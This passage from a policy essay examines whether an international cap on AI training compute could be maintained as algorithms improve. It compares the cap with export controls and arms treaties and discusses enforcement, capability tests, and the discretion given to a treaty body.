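
Disagreement would also have a different effect under a training cap. When Wassenaar members can't agree to raise a limit, exporters fill in unnecessary applications, but if the parties to a training cap can't agree to lower it, the models that developers can legally train become more dangerous each year. Scher and colleagues write that their draft resists pressure to weaken it, because the council must be unanimous to relax a threshold. But members can use the same vetoes to block a cut.

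A late cut may not help either, because it has no effect on models already trained. Barnett points out that the largest openly published models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

Governments have sometimes accepted numerical limits that required them to give up weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. In both cases the negotiators knew the final numbers when they signed. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, which ended two years later.

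The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a closer precedent. Its members have tightened their limits repeatedly, and if they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can bind them all. This is good evidence that a treaty can last while its limits fall. It helped that chemical companies had substitutes to sell and that everyone knew the limits would end at zero. AI developers under a falling cap would have no substitute to sell and wouldn't know where the cap would end.

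### A cap of 10²⁴ over ten years

Suppose again that the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months. Five years contain 7.5 halvings, a 181-fold reduction, so the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 5.5 × 10²¹. That is below 10²², and the MIRI draft now requires no approval under that level. Ten years contain 15 halvings, so the cap would have to fall 32,768-fold, to 3.1 × 10¹⁹.

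The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, or 8.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The cap would equal one day's work for one such chip after nine years and about nine hours' work after ten. Other rates give very different dates:

| Halving time | Fall per year | Cap after five years | Years until the cap equals one H100-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5.1 × 10²² | 15.8 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 9.0 |
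| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.6 |
| 2 months | 60-fold | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 |

The fastest rate can't last for a decade, because it would bring the cap below two million operations, which a phone performs in less than a thousandth of a second. The smallest figures in the other rows are doubtful too, since the MIT measurements suggest that savings in large training runs may not carry over to small ones.

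The cap would become very hard to enforce well before it reached those levels. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After five years, when the cap had fallen 181-fold, officials would have to lower the limit on chips to about 0.09 of an H100 to keep that delay at two years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would then cover most home computers.

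Scher and colleagues see this problem. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think that doing so would be wrong. A reader who commented on MIRI's explanation thought that 10²⁰ operations, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence. The reader argued that nobody could realistically enforce a cap that low, so the plan should not depend on enforcing one.

Finding hidden chips is difficult even at the starting level. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site just below that size could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. Hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner.

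The paper calls the threshold below which a measure no longer works the "enforcement breaking point". It argues that as the cap falls, the search for hidden chips is the first measure to stop working. Governments could still monitor declared sites, and they could track new chips because few factories make them. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce if governments found the existing chips early, while a forbidden training run still needed many of them.

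### Slowing the progress that weakens the cap

The calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace under a ban, but a ban might slow that progress. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and fewer would work on training methods if nobody could use the results. The MIRI draft also restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing it needs. Under the draft, larger permitted training runs could use only methods from an approved list, so inspectors might notice a new method.

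If success meant that the computing needed halved every four years instead of every eight months, the cap would have to fall less than sixfold in ten years, to 1.8 × 10²³. It would take 54 years to fall to what an H100 can compute in a day. The possibility of slowing progress this way is the best reply to the argument from export limits, because Cold War officials never tried to stop Western companies from making computers faster.

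Enforcing such a ban would be much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview a group that size and track where its members work. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop an entirely different approach to AI. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections.

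AI systems that do research themselves would make restrictions on people far less effective, as Barnett also notes. OpenAI has said it aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so the longer governments take to agree on a ban, the more research those models could do under it.

A research ban also needs its own definitions. The draft covers methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing required, and officials would have to decide what those words mean. The ban would make the numerical limit more stable by giving them discretion over which ideas researchers can pursue.

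### A lead over rivals or an absolute bar

Supporters of a ban can also object that export controls had a different aim. CoCom wanted the West to stay several years ahead of the Soviet Union, so it could allow exports of old computers as new ones appeared. Officials also had to let ordinary trade continue and let their countries' companies compete with foreign suppliers. Under a worldwide ban on training, there would be no such competition, at least if every important country joined, and the limits wouldn't have to follow the market. On this view, officials raised the computer limits many times because their aim was modest, so the increases are poor evidence about a ban.

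This is partly right, because foreign competition and lost sales explain much of the record, and those pressures would be weaker under a global treaty. But export controls protected a lead, which can survive some failures. If a Soviet laboratory obtained one forbidden computer, the West was still ahead. By contrast, Scher and colleagues write that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once".

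A permanent ban must never fail, which is very demanding over a long period. If a ban has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing within 50 years. With any steady yearly risk, it will eventually fail. The delay could still be very valuable, especially if people used it to make AI safer, but that supports a long ban rather than a permanent one.

### Several limits at once

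A single measure can leave out something important, as total processing performance (TPP) left out the H20's fast memory. The MIRI draft therefore limits unmonitored chips by both computing capacity and memory. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, while it takes 107 to exceed the computing limit. Unlike the American chip rule of 2022, the draft applies if a set of chips exceeds either limit.

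Adding limits probably slows the decline, since a method that saves computing may not save memory. But officials must keep each added limit up to date, and the limits aren't independent. A smaller model needs less computing and less memory, and developers can also save memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Barnett warns that developers may learn to train one model across many small clusters, each of them legal, over ordinary internet connections. He suggests responding with a cap on memory or a lower limit on cluster size.

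### Testing what models can do

If the trouble is that training compute is only a proxy for what an AI can do, a treaty could limit abilities directly. Finke's examples are the ability to copy itself without help, do a large share of people's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. A rule like this wouldn't go out of date when training became cheaper.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI made a similar suggestion, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would then move in the direction AI companies prefer, as the old computer limits did, so regulators would have to resist raising them too soon.

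The main objection to tests is that they come too late. If a test reveals a forbidden ability, the model already exists and somebody may have copied it. Testing the model at intervals during training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Test results can also go out of date. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting might make an old model do much better on a critical test. A model could pass one year and fail two years later with no change to its parameters, when thousands of people already have it. Finke adds that nobody has written a definition of dangerous ability that would hold up against developers who want to get around it.

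Tests are more useful for setting the number than for replacing it. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could test models from permitted training runs and lower the thresholds if the models were more capable than expected. These tests would give it better evidence than BIS had for most of its limits, but officials would still have to decide what level of capability is too high.

### The power to change the ban

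Most of these replies give more discretion to whoever enforces the ban. In the MIRI draft, the technical body could change the training thresholds, the number of chips people may keep unmonitored, the list of approved methods and the boundaries of forbidden research. It could also allow exceptions for uses the Director-General considers safe, subject to a veto. In the earlier version on the book's website, *Article IV* required a two-thirds vote of the council for each exception.

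The thresholds also affect when governments may use force. The draft allows a country, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft presumes that aim when a developer exceeds the cap without permission, so a lower cap would let governments treat more projects as targets. The Director-General could act alone to lower the cap for up to 30 days.

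The draft includes checks on this power. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can dismiss them at any time. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues included a careful review process partly because they worry that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions.

These checks mostly protect the two countries on the council. Other countries can recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them and can amend the treaty for everyone if its own members all agree. A country that thought the cap had fallen too far could leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it first gave up or disabled its larger clusters of chips.

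The enforcer could set the cap too low or too high. A cautious official would tend to lower it too far, since that inconveniences researchers, while lowering it too little may get the official blamed for a catastrophe. But the two governments with vetoes also have the largest AI industries, and they might block cuts that hurt their own companies.

Courts might also object to so much discretion, as American judges did in the Bernstein case on encryption. A ban on publishing AI research would raise a similar question about free speech. Scher and colleagues cite an American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, but acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved.

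Negotiators could limit the enforcer's power by setting a floor, for example by requiring every member's parliament to approve any cap below 10²². But if the computing needed continued to halve every eight months, a cap lowered from 10²⁴ to keep pace would reach that floor in less than four and a half years. After that, the ban would weaken unless the parliaments agreed to extend the enforcer's power.

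Finke recommends a treaty with a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A deadline forces governments to renew the enforcer's mandate openly. Finke admits that it also gives AI companies a date to prepare for and an occasion to lobby.

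Even five years may be a long time. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which both continue to install chips. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can catch up faster, and its rival has less time to respond. In the main example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but under six months if it began after two years. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

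These figures rest on illustrative assumptions, including that the total computing power of chips doubles every six months. They still raise a problem for Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause AI development from 2035 to 2040. A limit on chip production would give both sides more time. The MIRI draft lets its council set such a limit each year, high enough to replace ageing chips and low enough to prevent stockpiling.
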